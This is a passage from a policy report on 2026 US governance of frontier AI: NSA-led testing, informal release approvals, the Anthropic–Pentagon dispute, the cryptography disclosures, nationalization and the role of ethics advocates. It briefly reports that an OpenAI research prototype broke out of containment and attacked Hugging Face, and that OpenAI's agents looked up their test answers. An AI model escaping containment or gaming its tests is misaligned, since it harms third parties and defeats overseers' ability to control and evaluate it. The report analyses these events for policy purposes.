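The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several ways the procedure could fail. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. The government would also collect sensitive details about the most capable models in its own computer systems, giving foreign spies another target. The order provided no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets.

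Officials often cite the final clause of Section 3 of the order, which states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. This is weaker than a ban on licences because it doesn't affect powers that departments already hold under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves those powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one such power against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it alone to sue the government for keeping a model longer than 30 days.

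### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about getting AI to the departments and agencies that use it for defence and intelligence. They must make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay" and buy from several suppliers. They must also ensure that no company can disable or weaken a system that American forces depend on, or make important changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against these policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

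The memorandum also contains the most practical offer of help to developers. It gave the agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, join in mock attacks and strengthen data center security. One concern is distillation, in which a rival copies a model's skills by training another model on its answers. Much of this help cannot be bought elsewhere, and none of it requires the government to decide which models the public may use.

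But the memorandum also makes the security agencies customers for the models they assess, so they aren't neutral judges, even though they don't share a company's interest in sales. A model that is alarmingly good at breaking into computers is a danger to American hospitals, but it is also a tool the NSA would want. The agency might want to delay the public release so that it can use the model first, or it might be lenient with a supplier it has come to depend on.

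Trump forbids the agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance was already illegal. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance, so the people who run an agency are the first to judge whether it has broken the rule. The public can't read the classified annex that Trump ordered on the most sensitive issues.

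### The testing framework, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in early August, as the June order required. The framework tests the hacking skills of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The NSA wanted access to "all" models, but later in August its deputy director declined to say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

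The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists some of what this left unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release, so a restriction on sharing could prevent another competent government from checking them.

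Under the accord of 29 September, by contrast, security agencies have no part in the checks. Basu notes that the one-page text mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for something stricter. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. In June the administration had taken Anthropic's models off the market, and by September the president was praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". No law had changed in between, so a company planning a release for next spring has little basis for predicting how the government will react.

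Within days of the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton in charge. The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, but he spent much of his career in finance and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so his appointment doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence officials will write the rules. A president can set up such a body without Congress, but it can use only the powers its members' departments already have.

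### Whether a release now needs approval

The claim that companies now need permission to release a model rests mainly on events over four weeks in June and July. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued its directive against Anthropic. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

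OpenAI complied the next day. It sent the government names of customers and the government gave feedback, according to Fortune (2026), which called the approach an "improvised licensing regime". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the general release, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July. The government had withdrawn the directive against Anthropic on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

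A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is correct as a statement about the law, since no statute requires a licence.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the law is irrelevant. The centre, a liberal think tank, thinks the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI publicly said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news". The centre is critical of the administration, and Conner wrote both this article and the one about open questions, so the two aren't independent evidence. But OpenAI had a strong financial reason to act as the centre describes.

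The limited launch lasted 13 days. If each day without a full release cost OpenAI the same amount, and refusing the request might have led to a ban, OpenAI should have accepted whenever the probability of a ban multiplied by its length was more than 13 days. Anthropic's ban lasted 18 days, and for a ban of that length, OpenAI should have accepted only if it thought the probability was above 72%. But on 25 June nobody outside the government knew when Anthropic's ban would end. If OpenAI feared a 90-day ban, a probability of just over 14% was enough to justify accepting. The true threshold was probably lower, because OpenAI could sell to some customers during the limited launch.

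A more innocent explanation for part of this is that the testing framework didn't exist yet. OpenAI described the limited launch as a temporary arrangement until it did. Altman later called the process "very productive" on television, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), but he has a reason to be polite because he will need officials' goodwill for his next launch. In the same article, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting. The finished framework may have made the process more regular and more truly voluntary, but outsiders can't tell without seeing it.

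So a company can legally release a model without asking, but doing so is a considerable risk if officials are worried about the model. This gives the government much of the power to stop a release, but without the duties that normally come with licensing, such as publishing criteria, giving written reasons and deciding by a deadline. The government hasn't published its directive to Anthropic. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the public knows its contents only through the company's description, which mentions "national security authorities".

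Export controls are also a poor tool for this job because they are designed to keep technology from foreigners. If the directive had worked as written, a criminal in Ohio could still have used Fable after a cancer researcher in Toronto lost access. In practice, Anthropic cut off its American customers too, presumably because it couldn't separate them from everyone else overnight.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the executive branch clear power to restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses the restriction and a court can review it. An official could still halt a release almost as quickly as now, but would have to give a judge reasons soon afterwards.

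### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Some secrecy is hard to object to. On 5 December, in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

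Secrecy gave defenders time they needed to change their cryptography. A software company can often send out a fix for a flaw within days, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm means changing every phone, bank card and server that uses it. Even OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move to the newer standards only in the first half of 2027, which is earlier than they had intended. If they had published their methods, criminals could have immediately started working on attacks against banks that needed another year to switch. On 2 December the NSA had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. A civilian regulator with no secure channel to those operators would have struggled to warn them without alerting everyone else.

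The drawback was that almost nobody could check what the companies and the government said. A hospital's security chief couldn't find out whether its patient records relied on one of the weak algorithms. Cryptographers outside the small group that knew the details couldn't test the claim that there was no immediate threat. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although its owners couldn't tell whether the findings affected it. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. That was useful to know, but it left many other algorithms in doubt.

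Britain's cybersecurity agency provided the one outside check. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, and said it saw no immediate threat, The Record reported. The agency has great expertise and nothing to gain from either company's share price. But it learned of the findings from the US government, and it belongs to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The only bodies to have publicly vouched for the findings were therefore the companies that made them and parts of two intelligence services that might want to use them.

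A deadline would have helped. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. That is too short for cryptography, but the companies and the government could have promised to name the algorithms by a certain date, or to let a panel of university cryptographers examine the evidence in confidence. Either step would have kept the methods from criminals and still given the public a way to eventually find out whether the reassurances were true.

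The companies also chose to tell the government first, though no rule for frontier AI required it. Another developer might have kept such a finding secret or sold it. This is a good argument for a law requiring developers to report such discoveries, whichever agency receives the reports.

### An agency that attacks and defends

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Both jobs need the same skills, which is an advantage because people who attack systems for a living know what a dangerous model looks like. But the jobs conflict whenever the agency learns of a weakness that both its friends and its targets share. It can tell everyone, which protects Americans but gives up a possible way into foreign networks, or it can keep the weakness secret and go on using it.

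The NSA has chosen badly at least once. By most accounts, it found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years so it could break into foreign computers. Somebody then stole EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The next month, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up computers around the world and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations had not installed it.

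Frontier models will produce far more choices of this kind, because a model that can find thousands of flaws gives the NSA thousands to either disclose or exploit. In the cryptography case, the agency could in principle read foreign messages that depend on the weak algorithms while it moves American networks to stronger ones. There is no evidence that it is doing so, but an outsider couldn't detect it if it were.

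A civilian testing body with cleared staff would avoid much of this conflict. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian ministry and works with the intelligence agencies when it needs their knowledge. Events in the United States in June and July also support this approach, since CAISI ran the further tests on GPT-5.6 even though the June order gives the NSA the leading role. The United States could use the NSA's knowledge in a test without letting the NSA decide what happens to the model.

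### Rules that nobody can contest

A developer whose model crosses the NSA's threshold can't challenge the decision in the same way as a drug maker that is refused a licence. The drug maker can read the standard, argue that the licensing office misread the data, and appeal. The June order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it doesn't entitle developers to see the standard or the reasons. Outsiders, such as a hospital that thinks the NSA is letting dangerous models through, have no way to find out what the threshold is, so they can't argue that it is too lax.

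Another problem is that there are no public criteria for choosing which partners get early access to a covered model. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST write and publish criteria based on what an organisation does, with advice from the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Publishing them would reveal almost nothing to an attacker, so it is hard to see a security reason against doing so.

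The federation's other proposal, to have federally funded research centres check the classified benchmark, is harder to assess. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so they could start fairly soon. But the Defense Department would choose them, and they already work for the agencies whose tests they would be checking. They would probably catch technical mistakes but seem less likely to tell the NSA that it had set the wrong threshold for its own convenience.

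American judges already hear classified evidence in private in terrorism and espionage cases. A developer's lawyers with security clearances could contest a finding before such a judge while the test questions stayed secret. This would be slower than a phone call from the White House, but a model can stay off the market for a few weeks while a judge reads the file. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both stayed off the market for that long anyway.

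### Harms that a hacking test misses

The June order covers a model only if it is good enough at cyberattacks. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but was mediocre at hacking, wouldn't be covered. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, so the government may still identify such a model, but the NSA doesn't use those tests to decide which models the order covers.

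The order wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July either. A review before release wouldn't have covered the research prototype involved, and the way OpenAI had isolated its tests was also at fault. A benchmark of hacking skill can show that a model would be dangerous if it escaped, but not whether the company can contain it.

Other harms fall even further outside the agencies' field. An employer may use AI that screens out job applicants with disabilities, or a chatbot may encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. The NSA has no particular expertise in either problem, and few Americans would want it to develop any. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in the focus of federal policy, from whether AI systems act in line with human values to how to protect them from attack.

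Defenders of the security agencies can answer that nobody wants the NSA to regulate hiring software, and that it should handle the worst dangers while other bodies deal with the rest. That is reasonable as long as those other bodies exist. But CAISI is tiny, and Congress has passed no general AI safety law. If the security agencies get the money and the president's attention, the rest of the work may not get done.

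### Control over critics and opponents

A president who can decide informally which models come out, and who gets them first, could use that power against opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration granting the Republican National Committee trusted-partner status before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, or delaying one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It also fears that officials could privately demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. The centre offers no evidence that any of this has happened, but argues that under the present arrangement it could happen without anyone outside the government finding out.

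The danger doesn't depend on who is president, because a future Democratic administration would inherit the same unpublished framework and ability to threaten companies with export controls. Anyone who would trust one party with these powers but not the other has a reason to want them set out in a public law.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The administration's dispute with Anthropic is a concrete example of this worry. It escalated in February 2026 during negotiations over the use of Claude on classified military systems. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Defense Department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the administration moved to label it a "supply chain risk", which can bar a company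 from military contracts and stop other contractors from using its products in military work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the next day, according to the Center for American Progress.

The department had a serious argument, because elected leaders answer for how the country fights and spies and a company does not. If it is wrong for Amodei to decide how much biological risk Americans should accept, it looks equally wrong for him to decide which lawful weapons their army may use. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't disable a system during an operation because it dislikes the target. The June memorandum addresses this fear.

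Anthropic's argument doesn't require a company to have any say over the army, because a supplier that refuses to sell something for a particular use leaves the government free to buy from somebody else, as the Defense Department did within a day. Refusing a sale is very different from selling a system and later sabotaging it. "Any lawful purpose" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because surveillance law dates from a time when no agency had enough staff to read everything it collected, whereas a model can read it all. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law or by rejecting them, and either decision would have more legitimacy than a contract clause.

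The "supply chain risk" label is the hardest part to defend. The government can choose its suppliers, but the label is normally for companies through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Using it on a domestic company after a disagreement over contract terms looks a lot like punishment.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the administration's measures after finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered the case. In August, the Center for American Progress wrote that the administration was still fighting in federal court to apply the label.

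In the dispute, the government had to name the law it was using and defend its reasons before a judge, and it lost the first round. The informal system for releases doesn't allow this kind of court review. OpenAI had nothing similar to challenge in June, because the government had only made a request.

It also affects how other companies will behave. The Commerce Department's export ban came less than four months after the contract fell through. The two actions may be unrelated, since officials had been worried about the hacking skills of Anthropic's models since April. But a company deciding whether to criticize the administration has to consider that they might be connected, and the government can't show otherwise because the directive is secret.

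### From soft nationalization to ownership

Some people think informal pressure is only the beginning and that the government will, or should, take fuller control of frontier AI. In soft nationalization, private shareholders still own the companies, but the government makes more and more of the important decisions through contracts, security rules and approvals. Full nationalization means the government owns the companies or builds the models itself.

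| Degree of control | What the government can decide | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, unless the developer agrees | June 2026 order |
| Emergency restriction | Who may use a particular model | Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Control through contracts | How models work in military and intelligence systems | June 2026 memorandum |
| Special share with a veto | Certain major company decisions | US Steel, 2025 |
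| State ownership | Whether to build the technology at all, and who may use it | Nuclear weapons since the 1940s |

The case for going further down this table depends on how dangerous the models become. If a future model could help its owner disable an enemy's power grid or design a plague, it might belong in the same category as nuclear weapons, which only governments own. A single national project could have military-grade security from the start. It would also end the race between American companies, so officials could pause development for six months of tests without losing customers to a rival.

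Giving the job to security agencies might not end the race with China and could make it worse. The Chinese government would probably see an American state project as a weapons programme and respond with a larger one of its own. But a government that owned its AI laboratories could more easily keep a promise to slow down. At present, an American president who agreed to a pause with Beijing would first have to get several private companies to obey.

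Ownership would also be expensive and legally difficult. OpenAI's reported valuation in September was roughly $1.4 trillion, so a 51% stake would cost about $714 billion. The government would still have to deal with Anthropic, Google and other developers, and researchers could leave any company it bought. The Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes. A president also couldn't act alone. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

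A larger objection is that nobody independent would judge a state-owned laboratory. The government would build the model, test it, decide whether it was safe and keep the results secret. It would also be the model's main user. The government's interest in power may be a more dangerous conflict of interest than a company's interest in profit, because the government also has an army and a police force. If one president controlled the only frontier models in the country, the courts, Congress and the press would have far weaker tools than the president they were trying to check.

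American nuclear policy offers a warning about giving one agency conflicting jobs. After the Second World War, Congress gave control of nuclear technology to a single body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and later asked it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Critics complained that the commission was too eager to see new reactors built to regulate them strictly. In 1974 Congress split the commission in two and gave safety to a separate regulator.

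Soft nationalization is much more likely than government ownership because it avoids the purchase price and keeps several laboratories in competition. But it can be less accountable. Congress would have to debate and vote on buying OpenAI, and the courts would hear the shareholders' complaints. A president can get much of the same control through requests, contracts and private warnings, without a vote. People who fear state power over AI may therefore have more reason to worry about informal control, which already exists to some degree in the United States, than about a formal takeover.

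Most of the security benefits don't require the government to own AI companies or security agencies to decide about releases. The NSA can warn a private company about foreign spies, help it vet engineers and test its defences. The strongest argument for government ownership applies only if companies can't protect their weights even with that help. This is a reasonable fear, because RAND judges that the highest level of security isn't yet possible, but if the technology doesn't exist, a government laboratory wouldn't have it either.

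## Giving a say to ethics advocates and the public

Company boards and security agencies both make decisions about people who have no say in them. Ethics advocates want to represent those people, but they have never agreed on which dangers to raise.

### AI ethics and AI safety

People who work on AI ethics mostly study harm that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, police cameras that identify the wrong person, and programs that set the pace of warehouse work. The best-known American groups are the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in 2017, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. People who work on AI safety worry more about catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can switch off. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, says in *Research Projects*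 that it focuses on "high-consequence, societal-scale risks".

The two camps want different rules. The plan that the AI Now Institute and its allies published in 2023 would ban some uses of AI, including emotion recognition and predictive policing, and require companies to show that a system isn't harmful before releasing it. AI Now also objects to the size of the companies, and has promoted an interview with its co-executive director, Sarah West, about how federal contracts and land deals keep AI in the hands of a few firms. Someone who holds that view is unlikely to see the security agencies as a safe alternative to the companies.

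CAIS has focused on frontier models, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Other safety groups go further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

People worried about AI's current harms and people worried about catastrophes need some different rules, because testing whether a model can design a virus won't help a warehouse worker, and banning emotion recognition won't reduce the risk from such a model. But most people in both camps want outside audits, published results and companies that pay for the damage they do, so they could support many of the same laws.

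### Whether talk of doom is a distraction

The camps disagreed publicly in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as underpaying data labelers and taking other people's writing without permission. In May, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Dario Amodei and three other Anthropic co-founders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

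The executives' signatures made some ethics researchers more suspicious. While an executive talks about extinction in ten years' time, he isn't answering questions about the hiring software his customers use today. The warning also helps promote the product, since customers may assume that a program capable of ending civilisation can handle office work.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls these stories about the companies' motives clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. He adds that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is a good defence of their sincerity, but it doesn't answer the other half of the complaint, because even sincere warnings can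 crowd out other subjects.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that half in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have limited time, though, and the experiments don't show how they spend it. The June order, which covers only models that are good at hacking, is some evidence that the worst dangers get attention first, although officials wrote it to address cyberattacks, not extinction.

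The division has also become less sharp. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* covers layoffs and automated warfare, both of which are already happening. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging present-day harm.

### The case for giving advocates authority

People who want ethics advocates to have a formal part in writing the rules, and not just the right to complain about them, make three claims that are each partly true. They say that advocates have no model to sell, that they speak for people whom neither the companies nor the agencies consult, and that they have often spotted problems years before anyone in charge did.

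Advocacy groups don't sell models, but they depend on funders, and some have ties to AI companies. DAIR started with $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. CAIS has received millions from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, became an adviser to Anthropic's rival xAI in 2023, for a salary of one dollar. AI Now's founders were working at Microsoft and Google when they set it up.

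These ties have proved less of a problem than they appear. CAIS led a campaign against Anthropic shortly before its stock market launch, and the Future of Life Institute's leaders joined in, which would be unlikely if early Anthropic investors controlled the groups they helped to fund. Donors probably have more influence over which problems get studied. Advocates whose income depends on alarmed donors also have a reason to keep them alarmed, much as companies have a reason to reassure their customers.

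Advocates' claim to speak for absent people is weaker. Some represent specific people. The Authors Guild, for example, has members who pay dues and can replace its leaders. Most AI groups instead have staff, a board and a mailing list. Their priorities can also differ from those of the people they speak for. Of the AI harms that 3,467 adults read about in a March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab, a British research group, environmental damage made them most willing to act and extinction least. A group that campaigns on extinction therefore can't claim that the public asked it to, though the issue may still be important.

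Their record of naming harms early is better. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex. *Gender Shades* reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A year later Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that all three companies had substantially cut their errors for darker-skinned women, while two companies not in the first test still made many. Publishing the results seems to have led the three companies to improve their programs.

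Gebru and Buolamwini didn't need anyone's permission to run their test because the programs were already on sale. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run a similar test on the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never released it. Advocates can use their best method on frontier models only if the developer or a government gives them access.

Early warnings have also come from inside the industry. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and other researchers, mostly at Google and OpenAI, described how a system might score well without doing the task its designers intended. OpenAI's agents did this in July when they looked for the answers to their test.

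A fair count would also include false alarms. Many advocates, journalists and officials warned that AI fakes would flood the 2024 elections. When Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known cases, they found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. Needless rules harm people too, so advocates with real authority would have to answer for the warnings that didn't come true as well as those that did.

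### Advocates inside Google

Google has twice given critics of AI a place inside the company. On 26 March 2019 it announced an external council of eight people to advise it on ethics. The members included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James over her positions on transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

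The council could not delay a product or demand a document, and Google could ignore its advice. But the council failed before these limits mattered, because of a dispute over how Google had chosen its members. Google probably wanted a conservative member to make the council look balanced. The staff who signed the petition thought that some views should disqualify a person from an ethics council. There was no rule to settle who was right, and any company that picks its own ethics board can expect the same dispute.

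Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. Gebru set conditions for agreeing, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. She wrote that if Google didn't meet them, she would discuss a date for leaving. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

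Even if Dean was right about the paper's faults, Google employed Gebru, sold the technology she criticized and decided whether she could publish. She could find a problem but had no protected right to report it. Google fired the ethics team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. The paper came out anyway and became one of the most cited in the field, but Google went ahead with its language models, and no one on the ethics team had the power to hold them back. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were in much the same position.

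### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Unlike Gebru, OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive for any reason. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors. Two of the six directors, Helen Toner of Georgetown and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had links to the AI safety movement.

On Friday 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley and two other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a threat to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it three days after voting for the removal. Within five days of his removal, Altman was chief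 executive again, and Toner and McCauley had lost their seats.

The staff had several reasons to side with Altman. Many admired him, and the board hadn't told them what he had done. OpenAI was also arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would fall through if the company collapsed.

Toner gave some examples in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. If she and her colleagues had published this on the Friday, some of the staff might have hesitated. Toner says the directors kept quiet partly because they feared Altman would undermine them if he saw the decision coming, but that is a weaker explanation for their silence after the decision.

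A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, that trust in Altman had broken down, and that worries about product safety hadn't caused the decision. The episode was therefore not a case of a safety board stopping a dangerous model. But if directors can't uphold a dismissal for dishonesty, they would probably find it even harder to halt a profitable model because of a risk that might never materialise.

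The board's power existed only in the company's legal documents. OpenAI depended on its engineers and Microsoft's computers, but the engineers could leave and Microsoft could withdraw its computers. A regulator that ordered OpenAI to hold back a model would be much harder to defeat this way, since engineers who moved to Microsoft would still be subject to the same law. Toner and McCauley also called for government regulation in a 2024 article for *The Economist*, writing that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

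### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

Advocates have had so little success inside the companies that they have mostly worked from outside. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and is "not a safe AI company".

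In *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write that CAIS led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. CAIS's earlier press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said only that it "joined" the coalition. The discrepancy is small, but a group that criticizes another organisation's branding should be plain about its own role. Support did grow from the roughly 430 signatures that the Swiss report *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) counted on the evening of the 19th.

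The list includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. It also includes people who normally oppose each other. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the AI safety movement, signed alongside Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. So did the founder of PauseAI, a group that wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything".

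The breadth helps to explain why the statement's only demand is that "we must reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power. It doesn't specify a law, test or date, and it's hard to think of one that both Verdon and PauseAI would accept. The hundred or so protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the 19th were more specific. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that one of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety.

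The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. But they are unfair to write that it did so "quietly", since the company published the new policy with its reasons. According to Constantin, CAIS also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put ideas Anthropic had already published into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not much reassured, because a company that opens with a modest proposal will probably settle for even less.

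Nate Soares, a signatory who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a more careful version of the main charge in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He admits that he isn't sure whether it is wrong to build a dangerous technology when others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Anthropic can't easily answer this by pointing to good safeguards, because Soares's complaint is about what the company does to end the race. Amodei could point to his calls for a slowdown and to the training delay he announced on 30 November, but Soares would presumably want much more.

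Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan, for her article on the company's split from the safety movement, that the company had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that when Anthropic faced similar criticism in September, it said that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and that it had been the first laboratory to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Neither response addresses the promise to pause.

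Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by the end of the first day the market valued it at about $1.76 trillion. Amodei announced the training delay twelve days after the statement appeared, but no public evidence connects the two.

The coalition chose Anthropic because, in its view, no other company makes safety such a large part of its image. Choosing a target this way is a reasonable way to punish hypocrisy, but it could also encourage other companies to promise nothing. The Future of Life Institute's index avoids this problem because its reviewers grade every company on the same questions. In July they failed one American, one Chinese and one European company (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company can respond to a poor grade by improving it in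 the next index instead of only denying the criticism.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral, which came last in the grading, complained that the reviewers' approach penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Mistral also called "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" a risk. That complaint seems weaker against the reviewers, who are also a small group, because the institute publishes its grades and no company has to act on them.

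### Nobody elected the advocates either

In an October interview, Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. She thinks any legitimate system has to be representative, transparent and accountable.

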